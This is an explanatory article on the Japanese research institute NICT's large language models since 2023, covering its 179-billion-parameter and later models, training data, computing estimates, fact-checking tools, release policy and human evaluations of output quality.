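# NICT's larger Japanese language models after 2023, including the 179-billion-parameter model

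## NICT and the models it has built since 2023

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is a Japanese research institute that answers to the Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications. Since 2023 it has built a series of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), trained mainly on Japanese text. In July 2023 it announced the first, a prototype with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and said that a model with 179 billion was already in training. By March 2026 it had also built models with 234, 311 and 208 billion parameters.

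In *生成AI時代の情報通信技術*, Kidawara (2025), an NICT executive, calls NICT Japan's only public research institute specialising in information and communications technology. Its work ranges from radar and optical fibre to cybersecurity. One unit, the Data-driven Intelligent System Research Center, builds the language models. Kentaro Torisawa, a specialist in language processing who joined NICT in 2008, and Kiyonori Ohtake have presented the work in public, and Jong-Hoon Oh led the project that produced the newest large model. NICT's *自己評価書 No.3*, a self-assessment for fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ended in March 2026, lists only 41 permanent staff across the centre's whole field, which also includes speech translation and sensor data.

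A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units in which each connection has a numerical weight. These weights are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. NICT (2023), in announcing its prototype, explains that this keeps the cost of training data low because ordinary web pages supply both the question and the answer, so nobody has to label examples by hand. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text a user types, so it tends to work better with the start of a sentence than with a question. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, teaches it to follow instructions or do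 a particular job.

### Why NICT came late to text-generating models

For years before 2023, NICT worked on language models that classify text rather than generate it. One such model, Google's BERT, published in 2018, reads a passage and picks from a short list of labels. A suitably trained BERT model, given the question "How high is Mount Fuji?" and the candidate answer "2,000 metres", returns NO. NICT used a BERT model this way in WISDOM X, its system for answering questions from stored Japanese web pages, and used the same technology in a dialogue system that checks on the health of elderly people. It also built a 20-billion-parameter model of this kind before it began working seriously on text generation.

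NICT deliberately preferred models that choose among preset labels because they rarely produce anything unexpected, while models that write freely can produce falsehoods, bias and material for abuse. It thought these problems would take time to solve and practical use was some way off, so it classed generative models as basic research and did not build them at scale. Torisawa (2025), in *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*, also mentions legal concerns, including Japan's personal-information law.

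ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that the forecast about practical use was wrong, but the worries about risk remained. NICT now judged that Japan urgently needed to strengthen its ability to develop such models, because weakness there might spread to other fields. Ohtake (2024), in *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発*, dates the start of full-scale development to March 2023.

### The case for a Japanese-built model

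NICT's researchers have argued that Japan needs its own models even if good foreign ones are available. Foreign developers train mostly on English, with only a little Japanese, and Ohtake infers that their models could drown out Japanese positions, culture and identity. He also makes this argument in a journal article (Ohtake 2025, *Research and development of large language models*). Torisawa wonders whether anyone a few generations from now will be able to tell Japanese animation from Disney's, and thinks that the content and tourism industries could disappear along with their distinctiveness. Both also object to the fees that would go abroad, describing those who pay them as digital tenant farmers (Torisawa) or digital serfs (Ohtake). They also want domestic models as a defence against machine-written disinformation.

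The cultural argument is a prediction, and neither man's slides cite a measurement of the effect. It also doesn't show that NICT needs to train a model from scratch. If the problem is too little Japanese text, a developer could train a free foreign model further on Japanese, which costs far less. Ohtake considers this option but objects on different grounds, arguing that Japan should not depend on foreigners for a core technology. He cites a worldwide Windows failure and the software company VMware's abrupt end to sales through hardware makers. He also warns that Japan will never have a domestic AI unless it builds up its own skill now.

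The two examples fit imperfectly, since a model that a user has already downloaded keeps working whatever its maker does. The point about skill seems stronger. Engineers learn to pretrain large models largely by doing it, and this best explains why NICT next built many models in quick succession, most of them as trials. The independence still has limits, because NICT trained its prototype on chips from the American company Nvidia.

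### The 40-billion-parameter prototype

NICT finished the prototype, which had 39.7 billion parameters, in May 2023. The work, including a user interface, took about four months, partly because the institute could reuse Japanese web text it had already cleaned for its label-picking models.

NICT prioritized completing the training run over quality. It did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the base model handled only short inputs and outputs and wrote unpolished Japanese. NICT said the model's performance was not comparable to ChatGPT's, though it could hold an exchange in Japanese.

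In NICT's published examples, the model continued a phrase about honeymoon plans in the Aegean, summarised a blog-like passage, and produced a list with the requested number of items. It also described the plot of a film about Motoori Norinaga, an eighteenth-century scholar, and a local screening committee that promoted it. NICT found no evidence that the film or the committee exists. It described such hallucination, fluent output that is false or has no source, as the other side of creativity. NICT chose these examples itself, and it admitted that the model often produced text that made little sense.

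NICT had also begun work on a search tool that compared the model's output with the training data and underlined sentences that resembled an existing page, so that users could check for copyright infringement.

### The series

NICT completed the pretraining of sixteen models in FY2023, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国立研究開発法人 年度評価 評価の概要* (2024). This yearly review of the institute prints NICT's own account of its results beside the minister's assessment. The best records of the 2025 models are two short summaries of projects on ABCI 3.0, a public Japanese AI supercomputer. Oh's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発* describes two small trial models, and Oh's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* describes the 208-billion-parameter model that followed them.

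The table leaves out PLaMo-3-NICT, a set of smaller models from joint research with the company Preferred Networks. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Size | Date | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40B | Finished May 2023, announced 4 July 2023 | First trial; a later account adds study of a smaller size with practical use in mind | NICT; the ministry |
| 13B | Within nine months of March 2023 | One version tested whether more training text improves a model | the ministry |
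| 179B | In training July 2023, due to finish mid-month; finished within nine months of March 2023 | Search for suitable training settings, at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3 | NICT; the ministry |
| 311B | Within nine months of March 2023 | Test whether greater size improves a model | the ministry |
| 234B | By March 2025 | None stated | Torisawa |
| 8B and 16B | 29 January to 30 March 2025 | Check the training set-up, estimate its speed and try out mixtures of data | Oh |
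| 208B | 15 April 2025 to 30 March 2026 | A model faithful to Japanese culture and identity | Oh |

NICT presented the FY2023 models as trials towards building a stronger one, which it wanted for what it calls virtual personality technology. This term refers to dialogue systems with a settled policy on what to tell users and how to change their thinking or behaviour.

NICT received the most official credit for its 311B model. The minister's part of the review describes it as the world's largest Japanese-specialised model, in wording that closely follows NICT's own. The record excludes multilingual models and concerns only size.

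The 234B model is the least documented of the set. In March 2025 slides, Torisawa lists it among NICT's prototypes and shows a sample of its output, but doesn't say when NICT built the model. It may be one of the nine FY2023 models that the ministry's review counts without describing, or a later one.

### What shows that NICT finished the 179B model

The 179B model was still in training when NICT made its July 2023 announcement. That was the only press release NICT's language field issued in FY2023, so no release announced the model's completion that year. The evidence for its completion comes from less prominent sources.

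The ministry's review gives the fullest account. It lists seven models that NICT finished pretraining within nine months of March 2023, two of which have 179 billion parameters. These two differ in the number format used during training. One used fp16, a common 16-bit format, and the other used bfloat16, which is less precise but covers a much wider range of values, making a long training run less likely to break down. NICT also put 358 questions to both versions and had five people judge the answers, so both were in working order.

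A screenshot in Ohtake's slides of September 2024 shows the 179B model in use in WISDOM-LLM, NICT's software for combining several AI systems. The screenshot contains different models' answers to a prompt about why people drink coffee after a meal. Several answers are labelled "179b-fp16" and include the explanation that caffeine activates an enzyme that breaks down fat. Six months later, Torisawa listed the 179B model among the prototypes NICT had already built.

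All of this information comes from NICT, since the ministry reproduced the institute's own account, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, three documents written for different audiences agree, and one of them shows the model's output, so NICT almost certainly completed the model. The review places completion no later than about the end of 2023, but none of the three documents establishes whether NICT met its mid-July target or which of the two versions was in training at the time.

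### A smaller successor, and what may follow

NICT's newest large model is a third smaller than the 311-billion-parameter one. NICT built it from scratch rather than from a foreign model, which is consistent with Ohtake's argument about dependence.

NICT trained the 208B model in three stages, each continuing from the model produced by the previous one. The first was a warm-up to keep the training error from running out of control and halting the run. The main stage used mostly Japanese text. In the last stage, NICT shifted the mixture towards practical tasks, and about 45% of it was instruction data (requests paired with suitable responses) and similar material. Because NICT had included some instruction data from the warm-up onwards, the 208B model was never a pure base model, unlike the 2023 prototype. NICT then fine-tuned it.

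Neither Oh nor the self-assessment gives a reason for the smaller size. One plausible reason is that a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same amount of computing. The 311B model had the least training text of the three that Torisawa compared in his slides, while the 208B model learned from more than thirty times as much. Torisawa also says that some small models have become clever by learning from the output of very large ones, a method known as distillation. Judging by the models it built, NICT appears to have moved from testing size for its own sake towards getting more out of its data.

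In its account of its language-model work for FY2025, NICT mentions no model larger than 311 billion parameters. It expects more varied fine-tuning to improve its 208-billion-parameter model, and it hopes that sharing data and know-how with companies will lead to a "more powerful" model, but it gives no size or date. It has also begun working out the concepts and requirements for a platform to evaluate many different language models. Spending in the wider field rose from 8.3 billion yen in FY2024 to 26.9 billion in FY2025, but that total includes translation and sensor work, so it does not show whether NICT is preparing to train a larger model.

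## The computers and the training data

NICT has published far more about its training text than about its computers. It has fully described the hardware for only one of its large models, the 40-billion-parameter prototype. Its published details about the text include even the number of sentences that workers labelled by hand.

### The computers

NICT trained the prototype on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, for 650.3 hours (about 27 days), or roughly 83,000 processor-hours. The finished model needed eight of the same processors to run. NICT used machines it already had. The prototype could handle only short inputs and outputs because NICT trained it on short passages.

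During FY2024 NICT trained two models of a newer design on the same 350 gigabytes of text, to compare them with its existing models. It limited their input to 256 tokens at a time, or about 500 Japanese characters, and the existing models probably had the same limit. NICT also updated its training software that year. The old software could handle at most 2,048 tokens at once. NICT has tested the new software with up to 16,384 tokens and found it 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

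Almost no information is available about the hardware used to train the next large models. In its FY2023 self-assessment, which the ministry has published, NICT describes the training text of the 179B and 311B models but not the processors or the training time. Its FY2024 self-assessment also omits both details for the 234B model. NICT does say that it trained four 13B trial models that year on ABCI 2.0, the predecessor of ABCI 3.0.

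Oh reports that NICT trained the 8B and 16B trial models of early 2025 at the same time on twelve ABCI 3.0 machines, eight for the larger model and four for the smaller. Training took about 45 to 50 days. Oh does not state the number or type of processors in each machine, so the models' processor-hours cannot be compared directly with the prototype's. NICT also identified practical problems in running long jobs on ABCI and found ways around them.

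The 208B model also ran on ABCI 3.0, but neither Oh nor NICT gives the number of machines or the training time. The project lasted just under a year, which is only an upper limit on the training time because the project also included data preparation.

NICT is more open about its trouble with fine-tuning, where saving a checkpoint (a copy of the half-trained model) took so much network capacity and memory that training sometimes stopped. NICT solved this with DeepSpeed and ZeRO3, software that uses fewer resources. It also stopped padding short examples with dummy tokens to make all the examples in a batch the same length, because the processors wasted effort on the filler. In a test with about 100,000 examples on 64 A100 processors, the new set-up ran about twelve times as fast as the old one. Dropping the padding accounted for a speed-up of at least 2.9 times.

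In 2023 NICT wrote that improving accuracy would require repeated training by trial and error, and therefore more computers. Ohtake argues that Japan trails the American technology giants in computing, so the quality and quantity of its Japanese text are among its few ways to succeed.

### From web pages to training text

NICT had a head start in gathering training data because, according to Ohtake, it has collected Japanese web pages for more than 15 years. It gathers around 20 million pages a day and had stored 66 billion by September 2024, which Ohtake equates with more than four billion paperbacks. He estimates that the archive holds about five times as much Japanese text as Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use.

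Most of this text is useless for training. Ohtake estimates that once NICT has removed the page code and kept only the Japanese, about 2% of the text is decent prose and about 10% is advertising. The remaining 88% or so is neither, and he warns that poor text harms a model regardless of the amount.

To filter its web text, NICT first had dozens of workers spend several months marking 2.75 million sentences from 15,000 web pages as needed or not needed. The aim was to keep the kind of text that appears in ordinary books. NICT then trained a BERT model, a label-picking type it already knew well, to make the same judgement. It ran this filter over about 38.1 billion pages and removed duplicates, which left 22.9 terabytes of text, or 3.8 trillion tokens by NICT's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

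Oh contrasts this method with filters that programmers write as fixed rules. A trained filter can learn distinctions that are hard to write as rules, but it also reproduces the workers' idea of what belongs in a book, which affects all the text used to train the models.

The filter explains only part of the growth in data, much of which came from a looser standard for what to keep. NICT had drawn the prototype's 350 gigabytes from about 40 billion pages, and it now got about 65 times as much text from a similar number. It had earlier used the same general method to build a 9.6-terabyte set that left out text the filter judged to be advertising or promotion. NICT then relaxed that condition and got 22.9 terabytes, so more than half of the larger set is probably text that the stricter rule would have excluded.

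NICT does not explain the change or say how much advertising the larger set contains. It had already passed the roughly 9 terabytes it aimed to reach by around 2026, a target based on an outside estimate of how much text OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The looser rule fits poorly with NICT's description of the set as high-quality, since Ohtake excludes advertising from his 2%. Some promotional text may still be useful, such as descriptions of products and places, but NICT has not published a test comparing models trained with and without it.

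Ohtake says that developers need to filter for abusive language and personal information, but he argues against removing every instance, because the model would then be unable to recognise such material. This argument is persuasive for a system meant to detect abuse. However, a model can also repeat what it has read, including somebody's address. By the end of FY2025, NICT had made several versions of its dataset, some with hate speech and personal information removed and some without. It had also built a detector for hateful and harmful text from 670,000 labelled examples. NICT does not say which version of the dataset it used to train the 208B model.

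### Choosing the method by trial

NICT tested its choices on small models before starting large training runs. In FY2024 it took a sample of about 500 million pages and prepared the text in four ways, combining two extraction methods with two ways of removing duplicates. One extraction method joined all the selected sentences on a page into a single text, while the other split them into blocks wherever they were far apart. To remove duplicates, NICT deleted either exact copies only or both exact and near copies.

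NICT trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of the four versions and asked each model 216 questions. Three people judged the answers by majority vote. The model trained on separate blocks with only exact copies removed did best. NICT doesn't report the scores, and with 216 questions and one model per version, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. NICT then tested the two best versions again in the 13B runs on ABCI 2.0.

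NICT tuned the training settings in the same way, trying 22 combinations of learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) and batch size (how much text the model processes before each change). The smallest batch it tested, one million tokens, gave the best result. With further variations, NICT built more than 40 trial models that year.

NICT runs these tests because, according to Oh, the quality and quantity of the text and the training settings often change a model's performance greatly, and in ways NICT did not expect. In FY2023 NICT trained one 13B model on 888 gigabytes of text instead of 350, and its accuracy on questions rose by about three percentage points. Yet some models that NICT trained later that year gained nothing from a larger dataset. NICT did not identify those models, but it said it would look more closely at settings and data quality. A wrong guess wastes far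 more computation with 208 billion parameters than with a billion, so small trials make sense even though their results may not always carry over.

### The larger dataset and the mix for the 208B model

In FY2025 NICT improved its text-extraction program to better handle tables, fonts and the narrow characters common in program code. It then reprocessed the earlier set of about 38 billion pages, which yielded 26 terabytes of text. NICT next added a stricter language check and a detector for "word salad", text that is grammatical but meaningless. Ohtake had listed both as planned work the year before. NICT then processed another 32 billion pages in the same way.

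The resulting dataset contains 44.3 terabytes of text from 70 billion pages, or about 8 trillion tokens. NICT believes it is the largest publicly known set of Japanese pretraining text. NICT also used the dataset in WISDOM X, which had previously searched a 5-terabyte index.

NICT trained the 208B model on a smaller selection of 12 terabytes, or 2.33 trillion tokens. It used 2.4 terabytes in the warm-up, 8.1 in the main stage and 1.5 in the last. The data came from the 44.3-terabyte set, NICT's own instruction data and a partner company, which Oh identifies as Preferred Networks (PFN). Oh describes PFN's contribution as synthetic data, meaning computer-generated text. Neither source gives PFN's share of the mix or identifies the model that generated the text. Both would be useful to know, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up its tendencies, and NICT wants this one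 to be faithful to Japanese culture.

NICT's instruction data has 128.7 million examples of 155 kinds, many of which NICT made by converting data from its older question-answering work. One converted set, on finding phrases that state a cause and its effect, has over 12 million examples. The sets that people wrote from scratch are far smaller, and one that teaches the model to answer requests at length has 6,523 examples.

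### How much text each model had for its size

NICT has not published token counts for most of its models, but its other figures allow an estimate. Dividing 22.9 terabytes by 3.8 trillion tokens gives about six bytes per token, or roughly two Japanese characters. At that rate, the prototype's 350 gigabytes come to about 58 billion tokens, or 1.5 per parameter. NICT trained the 179B and 311B models on the same 350 gigabytes, so they had far less text per parameter.

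The table applies the same method to the other models. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the last column compares this product with the prototype's as a rough measure of the computing involved. NICT published the token counts for the 9.6-terabyte and 12-terabyte sets. The other token counts and all the computation figures are estimates, which assume that each model was trained on its text once.

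| Model | Training text | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Calculation (40B = 1) | Source for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40B | 350 GB | 58 billion | 1.5 | 1 | NICT |
| 179B | 350 GB | 58 billion | 0.3 | 4.5 | NICT |
| 311B | 350 GB | 58 billion | 0.2 | 8 | NICT |
| 13B, larger dataset | 888 GB | 147 billion | 11 | 0.8 | NICT |
| 234B | 888 GB | 147 billion | 0.6 | 15 | NICT |
| 16B, FY2024 | 9.6 TB | 1.6 trillion | 100 | 11 | NICT |
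| 8B, ABCI 3.0 trial | 2.7 TB | 450 billion | 56 | 1.6 | Oh |
| 16B, ABCI 3.0 trial | 2.7 TB | 450 billion | 28 | 3 | Oh |
| 208B | 12 TB | 2.33 trillion | 11 | 210 | NICT |

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, examined how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. It found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which has become a well-known yardstick. By that measure, the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

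NICT's 179B model had about a fifth of that ratio. The 311B model had even less text for its size and would have needed about a hundred times as much to meet the yardstick. Such shortages are expected in trial models, but they make size a poor guide to how much the models could learn. The 208B model has a ratio of 11, more than half the yardstick of 20.

The yardstick is now mainly of historical interest. Developers often train far beyond it, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability. NICT's 16B model of FY2024, for example, was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. It took more computation to train than the 311B model, although it was about a twentieth of the size.

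NICT has not described the hardware used to train the 208B model, but the training took roughly 200 times as much calculation as the prototype's. To reach 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed about 4.2 trillion tokens, or around half of the 44.3-terabyte set. NICT does not say why it stopped at 2.33 trillion. One likely reason is computer time, since the extra text would have added nearly 80% to the calculation. Another may be that NICT was still building the larger set during the same year.

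The true ratios could be higher than these estimates if NICT ran some models through their text more than once, or lower if it prepared text that a model never read. The prototype's hardware record allows for repeated passes, because a single pass would have used only about 15% of what 128 A100 processors can do at their rated speed in 650 hours. Well-tuned training runs use two or three times that share. Inefficient software could equally explain the gap, and NICT did find a faster set-up later.

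The choice of tokenizer matters even more. Ohtake estimates that OpenAI's tokenizer, tiktoken, would split the same 22.9 terabytes into 8.0 trillion tokens instead of 3.8 trillion. Counted that way, the 208B model would have at or slightly above 20 training tokens per parameter on the same text, while the 311B model would still have less than one token per parameter.

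## Who has used the models, and why most were not released

NICT has been the main user of its large models, which it runs in its experimental tools. It also supplies prototypes and training text to companies under joint-research agreements. The public can download only some smaller models that NICT developed with PFN.

### How WISDOM-LLM works

NICT built WISDOM-LLM to make up for what Torisawa sees as three weaknesses of language models: they state falsehoods, their ideas are commonplace, and their answers vary too little. His remedy is to apply several different systems to the same problem. A developer specifies which system passes its output to which in a short description that NICT calls a "thinking pattern". For instance, a pattern can send a prompt to several language models and pass their answers to WISDOM X, which looks for related web pages.

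All the steps run in parallel without waiting for one another. Ohtake says they produce many results so that users can easily find something useful. In the long run, he wants a language model to design the patterns itself.

### Checking a claim about coffee

Ohtake's screenshot of the coffee question shows a pattern for checking claims. The reason the 179B model gave for drinking coffee after a meal was that caffeine helps break down fat by activating the enzyme lipase.

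WISDOM-LLM turned this claim into a question about why the caffeine in coffee promotes the breakdown of fat. WISDOM X then searched its web pages for answers and found a passage that also states that caffeine activates lipase. Ohtake stresses that the system looks for reasons a statement would be true, not just for pages with similar wording.

Each result has two scores, one for cause and effect and one for entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. The passage about lipase scored 0.960 and 0.996.

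The screenshot lists seven results, all with entailment scores of 0.988 or higher. Four concern the 179B model's answer. The other three concern answers from the 13B and 40B models, which instead gave as the main reason that caffeine helps digestion by stimulating gastric juice. Both explanations may be true, but the scores don't help a reader choose between them.

The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem. The best-scoring passage comes from a manual-therapy clinic's blog post about dieting with coffee, and another comes from a diet blog. A match therefore shows only that somebody wrote the claim. The check is also not independent of the model, because NICT collected both the model's training text and the pages that WISDOM X searches. A popular error could appear in both the answer and its evidence.

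Some matches are also weak. One of the 13B models generated the claim that chlorogenic acid, a substance in coffee, slows the ageing of skin. The key sentence the system picked out states only that chlorogenic acid is a polyphenol, yet it scored 0.993. Ohtake says that NICT eventually wants to rate the reliability of the web text too.

### From demonstration to trial

NICT developed the checker into a service called WISDOM-CE. The plan for this work, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI安全性強化に向けたLLM生成テキストの検証・分析・改善等支援技術の研究開発* (2025), included adding national and local government documents to the pages being searched, which should help more with claims about public policy than with claims about unrelated topics.

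The ministry required the system to generate an average of at least 16 questions for each fragment of text, roughly a clause, and to include a suitable answer in its top three for at least 90% of questions. Questions that produced no answer did not count, because the ministry took a missing answer as a sign that the claim was unreliable. This rule could penalise claims that are true but obscure.

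NICT's FY2025 self-assessment gives no results for these targets, but it reports that the original method was too slow because it put many questions to WISDOM X and used several AI systems to rank the answers. NICT replaced it with a classifier that sorts passages by their relation to the claim, such as support, contradiction or possible counterargument, and picks out the most important sentence. Together with other improvements, this change made the system about nine times as fast.

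In NICT's example, a model recommended a hamster as an indoor pet, and WISDOM-CE found a warning that keeping hamsters can trigger asthma attacks in people prone to allergies. An unnamed news organisation has taken part in a trial of the service. The ministry designed the service to check text from any developer's model, so the trial does not show that anyone outside NICT has used the 179B or 208B model.

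### Counterarguments, ideas and parliamentary answers

Another tool on the platform writes counterarguments backed by web pages. Ohtake's example is a reply to the false claim that Japan's health ministry is using COVID vaccines to reduce the population. He admits that NICT's models are not yet good enough for this work, and the one he used was only a base model. He still prefers counterarguments to automatic deletion. He thinks deletion could easily become censorship because nobody can identify fake news with complete accuracy. He would rather have many AI systems criticise one another and let people decide.

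NICT has also built a generator of future scenarios. Given the phrases "develop a dialogue system" and "elderly people", it suggested using the system to protect elderly people from investment fraud and to plan a barbecue with their neighbours. Torisawa reports that his team had considered none of the generator's suggestions while working on such a system, but had already considered everything OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed in June 2023. NICT selected these examples, and Ohtake says the generator also produces poor scenarios.

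The tool for drafting answers to questions in parliament and local assemblies uses the language model only to write search questions, then returns extracts from government documents. Torisawa explained that hallucination makes it unsafe to use the model's own text. He compared the extracts with an official's real answer about translation services and highlighted the wording the tool had found.

He also planned to use NICT's models to predict criticisms of a draft answer and suggest replies. In his example, the model generated a criticism that the internal affairs ministry was developing translation technology without using it, but Torisawa notes that the ministry does use it. An official preparing for hostile questions might still find the criticism useful, since opponents can also get facts wrong, but someone would have to check it first.

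In FY2025 NICT also combined its newest large model, the 208B model, with WISDOM-LLM to develop its virtual personality technology. It says it evaluated how well this worked but does not report the result.

### What companies received

By July 2023, NICT had shared with Japanese research groups what it learned from training the prototype, and it planned joint research with a wider range of domestic organisations.

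In 2024 NICT started joint research on hallucination with the telecoms company KDDI. Mobile World Live, a trade news site, reported that the partners would use NICT's web archive and KDDI's own methods for controlling hallucination. They also planned to work with map images and information about the buildings they show. The research was the first phase of a project by the ministry and NICT to strengthen Japan's ability to develop language models.

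The government paid for much of this sharing through supplementary budgets, which add money during a fiscal year. NICT used funds from the FY2023 supplementary budget to supply companies with up to 22.9 terabytes of Japanese text and with prototype models. Torisawa does not identify the companies or the prototypes they received. NICT has also given partners Japanese translations of research papers as training text.

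By March 2026 NICT had ten partners in this scheme, eight of which had joined during the previous year. PFN is the only one named in the self-assessment. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Sarashina series of Japanese models, may be another, since it began joint research with NICT on 18 February 2026. SB Intuitions trains the models, while NICT provides language data and methods for detecting and suppressing inappropriate output (NICT, 2026). They also plan to develop ways to measure a model's safety.

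The KDDI and SB Intuitions projects suggest that companies mainly want NICT's text and its safety research. Neither announcement mentions a company using one of NICT's large models. A company with its own models gains little from a prototype trained on a small amount of text, but it would struggle to reproduce NICT's web archive.

In the most prominent agreement, PFN announced on 18 September 2025 that it would work with NICT and the data-centre company Sakura Internet to build an "ecosystem" for Japanese generative AI. According to The Japan News' *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025), NICT supplies the Japanese data and builds a model with PFN. The government expects Sakura Internet to offer the model from data centres in Japan and hopes that ministries, local authorities and companies will use it.

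NICT counted 75 news reports about the agreement and says that many companies then contacted it about language models. It has since started joint research with both companies, which are trying out its data and software with the aim of using them commercially.

### The models anyone can download

The work with PFN also produced PLaMo-3-NICT. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers base models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. The partners had not intended to publish them but, according to NICT, changed their minds because the models proved more accurate than PFN's earlier ones of similar size. PFN then used them to develop a commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, whose beta release Oh dates to March 2026.

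NICT used PFN's synthetic text in the 208B model and gave PFN access to its own Japanese web text. Neither partner has said how much of PLaMo-3-NICT's training text came from NICT.

Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* gives more detail about a later version with 31 billion parameters, which PFN distilled from a 120-billion-parameter model. The larger model's training text was about 44% English and 31% Japanese, and the rest was program code and other material. It included public datasets from foreign organisations such as Nvidia. The 208B model learned mainly from Japanese text, but not every model with NICT's name did.

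Users must accept PFN's licence before downloading this version. Personal and academic use is free. A business may also use the model for free if it registers with PFN and neither it nor an affiliated company has annual revenue above one billion yen. Larger businesses need a separate commercial licence. Purely internal use by a company counts as commercial.

The licence also requires anyone who trains another model on this model's output to release the new model under the same terms and include "PLaMo" in its name. PFN can change the terms after giving notice. The licence is much more restrictive than an ordinary open-source licence, but it allows research and small-scale commercial use anywhere in the world.

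### The arguments about open release

NICT's accounts of its 179B, 234B, 311B and 208B models mention no public download. Oh's summary of the 208B project gives an address for the PLaMo-3-NICT models but none for the 208B model. NICT says it supplies its prototypes through joint research.

Ohtake gives the clearest reasons for caution. He thinks it is important to keep Japanese data and models from going abroad, and in discussing disinformation he doubts that releasing them as open source is wise. NICT's models can write fake news and scripts for telephone fraud, and he shows one generating a fake newspaper report of a deadly volcanic eruption. He also expects many "stray" AI systems to appear, with unknown developers and operators.

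Misuse is a reasonable concern but a weak reason to withhold these particular models. Ohtake himself points out that a model does not need to be very accurate to produce fake news, and free foreign models are already available, so keeping NICT's prototypes private would do little to hinder propagandists.

Keeping the data in Japan makes more sense as a commercial strategy, since NICT would lose one of its few advantages over foreign competitors if it gave the text away. By Ohtake's own reasoning, though, the policy has a drawback, because withholding the largest collection of Japanese text leaves foreign models short of it.

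A mistake elsewhere in NICT's language research is a better argument for controlled sharing. On 12 March 2026 NICT published a collection of speech recordings for research, then discovered that the recordings of 115 of the 500 speakers mistakenly contained names or similar forms of address. It withdrew the collection, began recovering the copies and apologised to the speakers. It now plans to have people check such data before release and to keep contact details for everyone who downloads it. A web archive of billions of pages is far harder to check, but under a joint-research agreement NICT at least knows who has a copy.

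LLM-jp, a project led by another public body, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), has taken the opposite approach. NII has published its LLM-jp-4 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use without PFN's revenue limit. It has also released the training text, the tokenizer and the development methods. Its main argument for doing so is transparency, which lets outsiders examine how the models were made and other developers build on the work.

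In *LLM-jp FactCheck*, Kiyomaru, Deguchi and colleagues describe a system that compares the answers of LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model with the text it was trained on. They found supporting passages for correct answers but often found none for wrong ones, which suggests that the model had not simply repeated errors in its training text.

WISDOM-CE cannot settle that question, because it compares a model's answers with web pages and government documents whether or not they were in its training text. NICT could run the same test on its 179B model, which is almost the same size, because it has both the model and the training text. Other researchers would need NICT to share both.

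## How the models' performance was judged

Outsiders cannot download NICT's large models, so nearly all the evidence about their quality comes from NICT itself. Its researchers have shown selected outputs in talks, and NICT has twice had people mark answers from several of its models. The government has graded whole NICT research programmes, but not individual models. Other Japanese developers' published scores on shared benchmarks give a rough idea of what models of this size can do.

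### One prompt about medicine and gambling

Torisawa asked various NICT models for a concrete plan that used gambling to help elderly people remember to take their medicine, an idea from a book on innovation. In his March 2025 slides, he gave three of the answers 120, 30 and 0 points.

The 120-point answer nearly matched a scheme that people in the United States had considered. It also added a new idea, a game about raising a virtual pet, like a Tamagotchi. The 30-point answer apparently proposed betting on whether somebody else had taken their medicine, which Torisawa thought was off target but might be worth developing. The third answer, he wrote, did not even come close.

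The slide's title gives Torisawa's impression that models with more parameters handle unreasonable requests better. This implies that the 120 went to the 311B model, the 30 to the 234B model and the 0 to the 13B model. The amount of training text does not explain this order, since the 311B model was trained on the least.

One prompt cannot show much more than that. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer well on one attempt and badly on the next, and Torisawa does not say how many attempts each model had. If size made no difference, three models would still finish in order of size one time in six. Torisawa also marked the answers himself, on a scale with no fixed maximum, and he already knew of a real scheme that a good answer might resemble.

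If the American scheme appeared in the training text, the 311B model may have recalled it rather than invented a similar one. NICT could check this with the copyright search tool it was developing in 2023.

Torisawa notes that distillation can also make small models clever, so his impression about size applies mainly to models trained the way NICT trained these.

### The first test with human judges

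NICT's self-assessment for FY2023 describes a much more informative test, which compared six base models: the 311B model, both versions of the 179B model, a 40B model and two 13B models. A separate model first rewrote each question as a prompt that a base model could continue. NICT kept the 358 questions that read naturally after rewriting, including "why" and "how" questions like those in its earlier research.

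Five people then voted on whether each answer was persuasive and suitable. For each question, they also chose the most thorough of the answers that passed.

The 311B model gave an acceptable answer to about 77% of the questions and the most thorough answer to 28%, the best result on both measures. The 13B model trained on the same 350 gigabytes of text gave an acceptable answer to 67%. NICT does not give a separate score for either version of the 179B model. It says that among models trained on the same text, smaller ones were less accurate, so both versions probably scored between 67% and 77%.

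By a rough calculation, the ten-point gap between the largest and smallest models is about three times the difference that chance would typically produce with 358 questions, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The three-point gain NICT found when it gave a 13B model more text is small enough to be due to chance.

A bigger weakness is that NICT asked the judges whether an answer was persuasive and did no strict fact-checking. The 77% is the share of answers that most of the judges found persuasive, including any that were false, so the share that were true could be lower.

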